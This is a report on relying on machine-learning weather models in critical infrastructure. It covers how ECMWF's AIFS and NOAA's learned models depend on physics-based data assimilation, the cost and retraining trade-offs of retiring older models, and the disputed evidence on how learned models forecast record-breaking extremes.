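# Over-reliance on AI forecasting in critical infrastructure: retiring older models, keeping fallbacks and the risk of correlated failure

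## Forecasts in critical infrastructure and the arrival of learned models

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society can hardly do without for even a few days, such as electricity, water, transport and emergency services. Their operators act every day on forecasts, mostly of the weather or of things that follow from it. Since the 1950s, weather forecasts have come from computer programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. Weather services are now adding machine-learning models trained on past data, which cost far less to run and are more accurate on many measures. Services could now consider switching off the older programs, but society might then come to depend on a tool whose failures it can no longer notice or cover for.

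In this report, a *physics-based model* computes a system's future state by solving physical equations, which weather forecasters also call numerical weather prediction. A *learned model* forecasts using rules that machine learning has fitted to past data. A *legacy model* is a proven physics-based or statistical system that someone plans to replace with a newer one, and *retirement* means permanently switching off such a system and its products.

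### Who acts on a forecast

An electricity grid operator has to keep generation equal to consumption from second to second. A day ahead, its staff estimate how much power people will use, which depends heavily on temperature, and how much wind farms and solar panels will supply. They use the difference to decide which other power stations should be running or on standby. A large thermal plant can take hours to start, so staff can't start one at the last minute to make up for a bad forecast.

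Airports and air traffic managers use forecasts of wind, visibility and storms to choose runways, set the number of landings per hour and call in de-icing crews. Emergency managers use them to decide whether to open shelters and whether to evacuate. Clearing a stretch of coast can take a day or more, so the evacuation order has to go out while the storm's track is still uncertain.

Flooding shows most clearly how a forecast leads to action. Suppose a weather model run at a centre in another country predicts 120 mm of rain over a mountain catchment in four days' time. A hydrological model then calculates how much of that rain will soak into the soil and how much will run off into the river, and predicts that the flow will peak at a town downstream a day later. Software compares that peak with the flow the river reaches on average once in twenty years. If the peak is higher, a duty forecaster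 decides whether to believe the forecast and, if so, alerts the flood agency. The agency's staff then lower a reservoir to make room for the water, close the flood gates and tell the police which streets to clear. Every step after the first relies on the predicted rainfall, mostly without checking it. The engineer at the reservoir has probably never looked at the weather model and couldn't easily tell a good run from a bad one.

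### From observations to a warning

A weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and cooperating states, draws on observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations. ECMWF (2025) puts the total at around 60 million quality-controlled observations. The estimate is still hard to make because much of the atmosphere has no instrument in it at any given moment.

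*Data assimilation* fills the gaps by merging the new observations with a short forecast from the previous run. For example, the last forecast might give 10 °C for some spot, with a typical error of 1 degree, while a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The best estimate weights each value by the inverse square of its error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the thermometer and the result is 10.4 °C. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does something like this for the whole globe at once, and also uses the model's equations to reconcile observations from different hours. This produces the *analysis*, an estimate of the present state from which the next forecast starts (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

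ECMWF then runs its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), on a global grid with points 9 km apart. The model solves the equations for motion, heat and moisture over a short step of simulated time, then repeats the process from the result until it has covered the days ahead. It has to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thundercloud.

Small errors in the analysis grow as the run proceeds, so a single run doesn't show how reliable it is. Forecasting centres therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same time with small differences between them. If the river overflows in 40 of 50 forecasts, the forecaster can give roughly an 80% chance of flooding, provided the spread of the ensemble is about right, which the centres have to check.

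At the end sits a person, who compares the models, allows for their known local faults and decides whether to issue a warning.

### What a learned model replaces

A learned model replaces the model run and leaves the steps before and after it in place. ECMWF's version is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network. According to ECMWF slides from spring 2026, it takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at 13 or 14 pressure levels, plus a set of surface values. It then predicts the state six hours from now. That prediction goes back in as the next input, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

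The network contains no equations of motion. Its developers train it on decades of past weather by having it predict conditions six hours ahead, comparing each prediction with the record, and adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. *AIFS* (2024) explains that the record is usually ERA5. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a consistent reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with one fixed assimilation system. In a second stage of training, the network runs on its own output for up to 72 hours, and the developers penalise the errors that accumulate.

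Building a model this way can produce forecasts that are too smooth or physically impossible. If the network places a sharp storm 100 km from the real one, a squared-error score calculated point by point penalizes it twice, once for the storm that wasn't there and once for the storm it missed. Developers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) call this the double penalty in their *Change Log*. A weaker storm spread over both places scores better, and Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation of learned models did tend to produce overly smooth fields. A plain network can also produce impossible values such as negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) presents a version with "bounding layers" that keep the outputs within physical limits, which substantially improved the precipitation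 forecasts.

Peter Dueben, who heads Earth system modelling at ECMWF, conceded in MeteoWeb's *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia* (2026) that a learned model can be harder to trust than one based on known equations. To address this, his colleagues looked at the model's forecasts every day and shared the results with other meteorologists. These daily checks are a sensible way to build confidence in forecasts of ordinary weather, but they provide less evidence about weather that a forecaster might see only once in a career.

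### Adoption since 2025

ECMWF put AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, into operation on 25 February 2025. It claimed gains of up to 20% over leading physics-based models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. "Operational" here means that the forecasts are openly available and supported around the clock, so that others can build on them. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025 with 51 forecasts per run. ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20%, giving surface temperature as an example.

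Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade of the IFS. ECMWF (2026) described version 2 as bringing the centre's first learned forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. That day ECMWF also stopped its real-time runs of machine-learning models developed by outside groups, but it kept running the physics-based IFS.

NOAA followed in December 2025, launching three systems at once. The first, the AIGFS, is a learned counterpart to its physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, explain that NOAA built it by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast model on data from NOAA and ECMWF. The second, the AIGEFS, is an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts, the counterpart to the physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). The third, the HGEFS, combines the 31 learned forecasts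 with the 31 physics-based ones, and NOAA found that it performed better than either set alone on most measures.

In a release carried in full by WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA credits the AIGEFS in one place with 18 to 24 hours of extra forecast skill over the GEFS, but in another calls the skill of the two "comparable". Wang and colleagues, who worked on the system, also wrote "comparable", so the modest reading is safer. They reported that the AIGFS forecasts cyclone tracks better at five to six days ahead but cyclone intensity somewhat worse. NOAA has since worked on that weakness in version 1.1, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026). This version has a new error measure and further training, and the agency says that it improves intensity forecasts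 and reduces the blurring.

Flood forecasting now uses learned models too. By the spring of 2026 ECMWF had added AIFS Single to the operational forecasts of the European Flood Awareness System and its global counterpart, GloFAS, both part of the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. Forecasters see the river flow based on AIFS Single as magenta lines over a grey range from the IFS, the physics-based ensemble. They can see at a glance whether the two disagree, but this comparison needs the IFS or another source for the grey range.

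Development has not slowed since October 2026. In November, ECMWF described a real-time prototype that forecasts directly from observations, without needing an analysis. In December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) presented experimental learned forecasts that reach six weeks ahead. ECMWF had tentatively planned version 3 of the AIFS for the last quarter of the year, with its exact configuration undecided, but no launch notice had been found by early December.

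### What the savings depend on

One reason to consider retiring physics-based models is that learned models need far less computing power. According to NOAA, a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS and finishes in about 40 minutes, while the AIGEFS uses about 9% of what the GEFS needs. ECMWF reports that the AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as its physics-based system.

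The most striking of these figures compare models that run at different resolutions. The AIGFS works on a 0.25-degree grid, which is about 28 km at the equator, and Wang and colleagues give 13 km for the GFS. As a rule of thumb, the computing a physics-based model needs rises with the cube of its horizontal resolution, because a finer grid has more points in both directions and needs shorter time steps. Coarsening the GFS from 13 to 28 km would by itself cut its computing about tenfold, so a fair figure for the AIGFS is roughly nearer 3% than 0.3%. ECMWF's factor of 1,000 has the same problem, since the AIFS runs at 28 to 31 km and the IFS at 9 km. The 9% for NOAA's ensemble needs no such correction because both ensembles run at the same resolution, and it may be the most informative of these figures.

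NOAA's percentages also leave out training, as Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, pointed out in CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*. Each version is trained once and then runs forecasts four times a day for as long as it is in use, so including training probably wouldn't reverse the comparison. Without a figure for training, though, we can't tell how much it would reduce the saving.

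A learned model saves no money while the older system is still running. NOAA now pays for the GFS and for another 0.3% on top. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's administrator, promoted the new models partly for their "lower cost through drastically reduced computational expenses", but most of that saving comes only when the old model is turned off. Even then, a service whose learned model starts from a physics-based analysis would still have to pay for that analysis. A finance ministry that sees two systems with similar scores, one at a few hundredths of the price of the other, will sooner or later ask why it is paying for both.

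For now, neither agency proposes to stop running its physics-based models. Erica Grow Cei, a spokesperson for NOAA's National Weather Service, told CBS News that the new models are not meant to replace the traditional ones. Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's director of forecasts and now its director-general, called the AIFS and the IFS "complementary" at both launches in 2025. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) describes the aim as "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths". In Britain, *Exploring future forecasting* says physics-based models remain the foundation of the Met Office's forecasts and severe weather warnings, even as its scientists test Google's latest learned model.

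There is no reason to doubt these statements, but they describe the present. In July 2025 ECMWF gave a technical reason for keeping the physics-based ensemble, saying it "remains indispensable" for high-resolution fields and for processes that couple the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. Ten months later AIFS Single was forecasting waves, and ECMWF reported that it did so substantially better than the IFS at medium range. The agencies are working hard to close the remaining gaps, and gaps of this sort tend to close.

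It is still an open question when a service could safely switch off the older system. Average accuracy can't settle this. Learned models already do better on many measures of it, but the reservoir engineer needs a usable number on the worst day of the decade, even if the main system is down or its output looks absurd. Whatever supplies that number is the *fallback*. The physics-based model currently has that role, largely because it was there first. How much protection it gives depends on whether the two systems tend to be wrong on the same days and in the same direction (*correlated error*), and on whether one bad input or one supplier's fault could make both fail at once (*common-cause failure*).

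## What learned weather models still take from physics-based systems

A physics-based model can serve as a fallback for a learned one, but the learned model also depends on it to work. Developers train the learned model on data that a physics-based model helped to produce, and every live forecast starts from an analysis produced the same way. According to an ECMWF conference poster, "Currently ML models cannot exist independently from the physics-based systems." A service that switched off the physics-based system completely would therefore soon lose the learned model too.

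### Physics in the training data

ECMWF trains version 2 of its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tunes it for another 7,900 steps on the centre's operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. Neither phase uses raw observations, so all the training data has already passed through a physics-based model.

In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain that assimilation fills the gaps between observations using the physical relationships between variables, and that learned models pick up those relationships from the resulting data. Suppose a satellite measures temperature over an empty stretch of the Pacific, where nothing measures the wind. The physical model's equations tie wind to the pattern of temperature and pressure, so the ERA5 reanalysis still has a plausible wind there. A network trained on four decades of such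 fields can reproduce the relationship without containing the equations.

Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that "much of the gain in skill" in the agency's new models comes from training on analysis data, much of it from the older numerical systems. The gains are still real, since the agencies measure them on weather outside the training data. But a learned model that beats a physics-based one has usually learned from decades of physics-based output, so its scores don't show how well it would have done without that output.

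A model trained only on reanalysis also inherits the limits of the data assimilation used to produce it. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues point out in *AI-DOP* that assimilation still wastes some of the information in satellite data, partly because it uses simplified formulas to link the radiation a satellite measures to temperature and humidity. These limits may eventually stop the model from improving.

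### Why an analysis needs a forecast model

The AIFS also depends on a physics-based system every time it runs. Four times a day, it takes the latest analysis from the IFS, puts it on a coarser grid and starts forecasting. ECMWF makes that analysis with 4D-Var, which uses a forecast model.

The thermometer example from the previous section shows why. It combined a forecast of 10 °C and a reading of 12 °C, with typical errors of 1 and 2 degrees, into an estimate of 10.4 °C. Another way to reach that answer is to look for the temperature x that makes this sum as small as possible:

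(x − 10)²/1² + (x − 12)²/2²

Each term is a squared misfit, measured against the error one would expect. Now suppose the thermometer reading arrives three hours later and is 9 °C, and that the forecast model has the air cooling by 3 degrees in the meantime. A starting temperature of x then implies a later reading of x − 3, so the sum becomes:

(x − 10)²/1² + ((x − 3) − 9)²/2²

The estimate is again 10.4 °C. Without the model, the 3 degrees of cooling would be unknown. Treating the late reading as if it had been taken at the start would give 9.8 °C, moving the estimate in the wrong direction.

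4D-Var extends this to all the observations in a 12-hour window. In its basic form, it looks for the starting state of the atmosphere, x, that minimises:

J(x) = (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + Σₜ (yₜ − H(Mₜ(x)))ᵀ R⁻¹ (yₜ − H(Mₜ(x)))

Here b is the short forecast from the previous analysis, and yₜ stands for the observations at time t. Mₜ(x) is the state the forecast model reaches at time t if started from x. H converts that state into whatever the instrument measures, such as the radiation arriving at a satellite. B and R contain the expected errors of the short forecast and the observations, and take the place of the 1² and 2² above.

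Finding the best x takes several rounds. In each round, the computer runs the model through the window from a trial state, compares the result with the observations and calculates how to change the starting state for the next round. To do this, it calculates how a misfit at hour nine depends on conditions at hour zero, using a simplified version of the model and a companion program that traces the effects backwards in time.

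So the model produces b, carries x through the window and guides the search. ECMWF also runs a set of parallel assimilations to estimate the errors in B, which also need the model. Without it, there would be no analysis, even if every satellite and weather balloon were still reporting.

Assimilation only needs the model for short stretches, however, so a service could stop its ten-day physics-based forecasts and keep running the model inside 4D-Var. The savings would depend on how much of the computing goes to forecasts and how much to assimilation, and the agencies' published figures don't separate them. ECMWF describes a planned refinement of 4D-Var's inner calculations, from 40 km to 20 km, as "extremely computationally demanding" and hard to fit into the daily schedule, so keeping assimilation would clearly still be a significant expense.

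Another option is to keep assimilation but use a learned model within it. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) presents a hybrid framework that does this for the IFS. It cites a study that reports "fundamental limitations" in the derivatives of learned models, which 4D-Var relies on to search for the initial state x. NOAA has tried assimilating surface pressure observations into learned models. *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, describes this as the agency's first attempt to decouple AI forecasts from operational initial conditions. Surface pressure observations are only a small part of the data 4D-Var uses each day.

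### A better analysis makes the learned model worse

In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS to cycle 50r1. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling) describes a new ocean and sea-ice model, closer links between ocean and atmosphere during assimilation, and a layer of snow on the sea ice. The upgrade also lets 4D-Var use temperature readings taken 2 metres above the ground from the whole 12-hour window, instead of only the first six hours. In tests, the short forecasts that feed the assimilation were 3% closer to those readings.

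Most of the physics-based forecasts improved too. Forecasts of tropical winds and temperatures at two heights improved by up to 7%, although those of 2-metre temperature in the tropics got 1–2% worse. Tony McNally, head of Earth system assimilation at ECMWF, told users in its spring presentation that the changes were known to have produced a more accurate analysis.

But when ECMWF started version 1 of the AIFS from this better analysis, its forecasts got markedly worse. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in 2-metre temperature grew by up to 20%. In a slide presentation, McNally calls the reaction "unexpected".

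This probably happened because the network had learned the errors in the old analyses during training. Suppose the old analyses were always 2 degrees too warm over winter sea ice. The network would learn to predict each overly warm field from the one before it. When given a correct field, it could not distinguish the corrected bias from a real cold spell, and its forecast may drift back towards the warmer temperatures in its training data. Because the new fields contain the same variables in the same units, the program would run as usual, and the problem would show up only in the forecast scores.

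To fix this, ECMWF retrained the model on about five months of trial analyses from the new cycle. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. The first added a final round of training on the trial analyses alone, but the network either overfitted to the small sample or failed to learn the new behaviour, depending on the size of the adjustments at each step. Mixing the trial analyses with the older operational ones worked better.

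The problem remained in the Arctic. ECMWF compared version 2, started from the new analysis, with version 1.1, started from the old one, for January to March 2026. Forecasts for the first five days improved broadly, but errors in Arctic 2-metre temperature were 30% larger. Clare and colleagues think this is probably because the trial data covered only mid-May to September 2024 and then December, which included just one month of Arctic winter.

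The 30% figure probably overstates the harm. ECMWF scored each version against the analysis it had started from, so the standard of comparison differed between versions. The losses were less evident against actual observations, and the new AIFS ensemble still generally beat the IFS on Arctic temperature. When both AIFS versions started from the new analysis, the retrained one did better, so retraining helped, although Arctic forecasts still needed work.

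A learned model is therefore tied to one version of the system that supplies its starting conditions. ECMWF had to launch AIFS version 2 on the same day as cycle 50r1, and it expects future IFS upgrades will very probably need a matching AIFS upgrade. Each time, someone has to run the new physics-based system over months of past or current weather before the learned model can be retrained. This could also affect other organisations, because ECMWF publishes the AIFS for anyone to run. A weather service that kept version 1 and fed it the new analyses would get poorer forecasts, and might not notice until it checked its scores.

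Moving a model between centres causes similar trouble. Google DeepMind's GraphCast loses accuracy when it starts from another centre's analysis without further training. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) addresses this problem. NOAA ran into it too when it adopted GraphCast, and fine-tuned the model on analyses from its own Global Data Assimilation System. NOAA reports that this helped particularly with starting conditions based on the Global Forecast System (GFS).

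NOAA also trained a version of GraphCast from scratch on GDAS data. Frolov and colleagues report that both versions predicted cyclones that were too weak, though the one trained from scratch had the smaller bias. This suggests that the choice of analyses affects even the kind of mistakes a model makes. Both approaches fit the model more closely to NOAA's own physics-based system, which also made it more dependent on that system.

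Further training can also make forecasts worse. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) describes a learned rainfall model that was fine-tuned on GFS analyses because live forecasts would start from them. Its forecasts of light rain stayed about the same, but those of heavier rain, at thresholds of 10 to 20 mm, got worse. The paper suggests that the network may have absorbed errors in the GFS analyses, but doesn't settle on a single cause. A forecasting service therefore can't assume that retraining will restore accuracy lost to an upstream change, especially for the heavy rain that matters to a flood agency.

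### What would stop, and when

If ECMWF switched off the whole IFS at midnight, including data assimilation, and kept only the AIFS, the last analysis would still support one more set of forecasts, but no newer ones could follow. By the sixth day, a reservoir engineer who wanted to know about rain four days ahead would be relying on a ten-day forecast, the longest that AIFS Single makes. The learned ensemble runs to 15 days, so it could cover five more days, but its forecasts would start from the same old analysis.

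ECMWF could borrow an analysis from another centre and probably get usable forecasts again quite quickly, with some loss of accuracy until it had retrained the model. This would work only while the other centre kept its own physics-based system. NOAA's learned ensemble depends on a physics-based system even more directly, because its forecasts start from the GEFS, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. If NOAA retired the GEFS completely, the learned ensemble would lose its starting points.

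The effect on training would take longer to appear. Developers could still train new networks on ERA5 and the old operational analyses, which would stay in the archive. But they would have no new analyses of their own to add, and Clare and colleagues found that including more recent ones improves the AIFS. The AIFS also couldn't use data from a new satellite, because observations reach it only through the analysis. ERA6, the successor to ERA5, wouldn't solve this, since ECMWF is producing it with a version of the IFS.

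The record that ECMWF uses to check its forecasts would also stop at midnight, but the damage would build up over years. Forecasters often score a forecast against a later analysis because the analysis has a value at every point on the map. They could still use thermometers, weather balloons and satellites, but these leave large gaps over the oceans and the poles, so an error like the one over the Arctic sea ice would become harder to find.

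A more realistic plan would stop only the long physics-based forecasts and keep assimilation and reanalysis. The learned model could then run much as before. The service would lose its second forecast and products that the AIFS doesn't yet provide at the required resolution. Fewer people would also work daily with the physics-based forecasts, which could make the old system harder to bring back in an emergency.

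### Forecasting directly from observations

Some researchers want to remove the analysis. In spring 2026, ECMWF said it hoped this would make forecasts more accurate and detailed, and deliver them sooner. It also wanted to end the "hard inter-dependencies" between its two systems, citing the trouble with cycle 50r1 as an example. It gave resilience as another reason, though it linked this to changes in the supercomputer market. It presumably worries that the machines its physics code needs will become harder to buy as manufacturers concentrate on AI.

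ECMWF's best-documented attempt is GraphDOP, a neural network trained only on observations. It learns to predict the next 12 hours of observations from the previous 12. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *GraphDOP* and reported forecasts that beat a simple baseline up to five days ahead.

The first part of GraphDOP's network assigns each observation to the nearest point on a global grid, with points roughly 1 degree apart, and turns the readings at each point into 1,024 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, and none has a preset meaning such as "temperature" or "wind". The second part moves them forward in time in three-hour steps. The last part can convert them into predicted readings for any place, including places with no instrument. To forecast further ahead, GraphDOP feeds its predicted readings back in as input.

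GraphDOP goes further than some other systems that start from observations. Lean and colleagues distinguish it from systems that train on a mixture of observations and analyses. Such a system may not need today's analysis to make today's forecast, but its developers still need a physics-based system to produce the analyses it trains on.

GraphDOP improved quickly. In June slides, ECMWF (2025) put its forecasts of the upper atmosphere one to two days behind. In later tests by Boucher and colleagues, it was about as accurate as the IFS outside the tropics for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that the IFS was more accurate, most clearly for upper-level winds and for the large-scale pressure pattern halfway up the atmosphere.

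GraphDOP did better than the IFS near the ground. Its error in 2-metre temperature started at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Its forecasts of 10-metre wind were better for all ten days.

These results come from one summer month, June 2022, and use the IFS at a much coarser resolution than its operational 9 km. GraphDOP also has an advantage on this test because it is trained to predict station readings, while the IFS predicts averages over grid cells. Boucher and colleagues found larger errors in winter, which they attributed partly to a lack of snow observations. The evidence shows that the method works, but not that a grid operator could rely on it in a January cold spell.

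The short forecast b in 4D-Var carries information forward from earlier observations, so a region with few readings today still benefits from yesterday's. GraphDOP, by contrast, starts from just 12 hours of data. ECMWF's researchers are trying to let it use longer sequences, which might also help it cope when observations go missing.

Aardvark Weather, described in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), replaces the entire chain from observations to local forecasts with one learned system, and its developers found that its global forecasts beat an operational baseline. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) claims to outperform ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on 91% of the measures tested. The paper attributes the earlier difficulty of doing this to errors in neural analyses, the estimates of current weather from which forecasts start. In recent benchmarks, analyses from leading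 neural systems had errors about as large as those of a 36-hour physics-based forecast.

Two months later, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) still described a significant gap between operational physics-based systems and models that work directly from observations. That is hard to reconcile with FuXiWeather2's 91%, and resolving the disagreement would require an independent comparison on live data. The paper's system, ObsCast, uses no physics-based data for training or forecasting and does well on short forecasts for one region. Such forecasts are useful for a local service but don't replace a global forecast for next week.

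Emergency managers also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out that end-to-end AI systems have so far given no estimate of their uncertainty, and tries to add one by training an ensemble. Until such estimates prove reliable, a flood forecaster using one of these systems would get a single river level instead of the probability that the current ensemble gives.

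Observations might eventually also supply a new training record. ECMWF researchers used a related model, AIFS-DOP, to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The reconstruction's errors in upper-level wind were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. But the grid was coarse, at about 112 km, hurricanes were too weak, and the air was too humid in dry regions such as the poles. ECMWF says that ERA5 and ERA6 will remain the trusted basis for training AI models.

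A compromise is to give the learned model both the analysis and raw observations. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses raw observations to improve the resolution and performance of global forecasts, and ECMWF has named combining the AIFS with observations as an option if the purely observational approach disappoints. This could improve accuracy, but a model that needs both inputs would still depend on the physics-based system.

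A working system based only on observations would be more independent of the IFS than the AIFS is, although it and the IFS would still rely on many of the same satellites. ECMWF isn't ready to pair the IFS with such a system. In spring 2026, after GraphDOP's improved scores had been published, the centre called 4D-Var "currently critical" to both its physics-based and learned forecasts, and judged that standalone learned systems were "not yet operationally proven".

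## Whether learned models miss unprecedented events

A service that keeps data assimilation could still stop its long physics-based forecasts. The main scientific argument for keeping them is that physics-based models should still work in a heatwave worse than any on record, because the equations of motion hold at 45 °C just as they do at 25 °C. A learned model is trained only on past weather, and the patterns it found there may not hold beyond the record. If they don't, a grid operator or flood agency would lack a reliable forecast when it most needed one.

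Zhongwei Zhang, a statistician who has tested this, says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that learned models' forecasts stay near past extremes "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The core equations of physics-based models don't change when weather exceeds a historical record, though these models have limits too, because developers tune their approximations of small features to observed weather.

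### Two ways to underestimate an extreme

Suppose that a certain weather pattern leads to 42 °C five days later half the time and to 32 °C the other half, and that nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Training a network to minimise squared error pushes it towards the forecast x that minimises:

½(x − 42)² + ½(x − 32)²

The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 37 °C, the average of the possible outcomes (the *conditional mean*). Its error is 25, compared with 50 for a forecast of 42 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, this network will never forecast a new record from this pattern, even if its training data contained hundreds of days at 42 °C.

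Smoothing, in which a model forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, gets worse at longer range because those outcomes spread further apart. An ensemble can avoid it. If half its members forecast 42 °C and half forecast 32 °C, it correctly gives a 50% chance of a record. But if the model fails to extrapolate, every member would be too cool because the training data contained nothing so hot. Better training can reduce smoothing, so only a failure to extrapolate would be a lasting reason to keep a physics-based model.

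Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, put the expected underestimate into a formula. Let δ be the margin by which an event exceeds the highest value in the training data. Then, for small margins:

average forecast − truth ≈ −αδ

Here α is how much more steeply the true outcome rises than the forecast just past the old record. If the forecast rises by only 0.7 degrees for each degree the true temperature rises, α is 0.3, and the forecast will be 1.5 degrees too low when the temperature breaks the record by 5 degrees.

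The formula relies on the relationship being smooth and, implicitly, on the model being accurate at the old record. It also requires α to be positive. Garg and colleagues argue that α is positive because training on squared error pulls forecasts towards the average, but they only sketch a proof. The formula also treats the extreme as a single number fed into the model, whereas a real forecast starts from the whole atmosphere several days earlier, when nothing may yet have broken a record.

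They then measured the slope α for ten learned models in two heatwaves and two cold spells, expressing both the error and the margin in standard deviations of the local climate. Five days ahead of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, Microsoft's Aurora had the steepest slope, at about 0.28, while the slope for ECMWF's AIFS was close to zero. In the cold spells, slopes ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, with the AIFS at 0.44.

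Squared error can't be the whole explanation, because one of the steepest slopes came from FourCastNet 3, which its developers trained on a probabilistic score instead. Garg and colleagues deliberately left physics-based models out of the comparison, so their slopes show that learned models underestimated these events, but not that a physics-based model would have done better.

### The evidence against learned models

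Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the hottest, coldest and windiest values at each location in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records, then looked for later weather that broke them. According to Physics World, the 2020 sample alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break them at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

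Sebastian Engelke and his co-authors compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based system. The learned models underestimated how often weather records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

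Sun and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly by retraining a model after removing strong tropical cyclones from its training data. This let them control what the model had seen, which they couldn't have done by comparing finished models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and Zhang's as reasons to worry that learned models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data.

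It is also a harsher test than a working model usually faces, because real training archives contain decades of strong cyclones. A global model can also learn about one place from another. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be normal on a summer afternoon in Seville. Most of the unprecedented events in these studies are unprecedented only locally, so they are weaker evidence of how models handle weather that has no close match anywhere in the archive.

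### Scoring only the extreme days

Zhang and colleagues measured forecast errors only in cases where a record was broken, which can give a bad forecaster a good score.

In a hypothetical summer of 100 days, the uncertain pattern from the earlier example appears on ten days, and five of those reach 42 °C. The other 95 days of the summer reach 32 °C. A careful model forecasts 37 °C for the ten uncertain days and 32 °C for the rest, while an alarmist model forecasts 42 °C every day.

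| Average squared error | Careful model | Alarmist model |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the five days at 42 °C | 25 | 0 |
| On all 100 days | 2.5 | 95 |

An alarmist model that predicts an extreme every day gets a perfect score on the extreme days but is useless for planning. If only those days are scored, false alarms aren't penalized, so the best strategy is to exaggerate. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

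Choosing days by their outcome can also create a bias that grows with the margin by which the record is broken. If the best possible average forecast is 38 °C and the record is 39 °C, the forecast is 2 degrees too low on days that reach 40 °C, 4 too low at 42 °C and 6 too low at 44 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Beyond the record* and conclude that a growing underestimate doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate. The same objection applies to the slopes of Garg and colleagues, who also selected locations by how extreme the outcome was.

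In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of score matters by comparing HRES with three learned models on the same forecasts and records from 2022, changing only the score. Zhongwei Zhang also led the earlier study.

When only the records that occurred were scored, HRES generally did best, as in Zhang's study. When false alarms were also penalised, the learned models did better at longer range, with Aurora usually first. Another score corrects each model's output statistically before measuring how much useful information the forecast contains. HRES no longer did best consistently on that score, and in a separate breakdown the models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about records.

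The counts of misses and false alarms, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why. The first number in each cell is the percentage of actual records that the model missed, and the second is the percentage of its record forecasts that were false alarms.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47 / 65 | 49 / 46 | 62 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 / 50 | 70 / 37 | 91 / 68 |
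| Aurora | 73 / 29 | 65 / 22 | 90 / 36 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 / 50 | 94 / 43 | 96 / 76 |

Biegert and colleagues also report how many records each model forecast in total, which makes it possible to compare correct warnings with false alarms. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 53 and raises 99 false alarms, while Aurora catches 27 and raises 11. An emergency manager who used HRES instead of Aurora would therefore get 26 more correct warnings and 88 more false ones. HRES is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is quite plausible for opening a cooling centre but less clear for evacuating a city.

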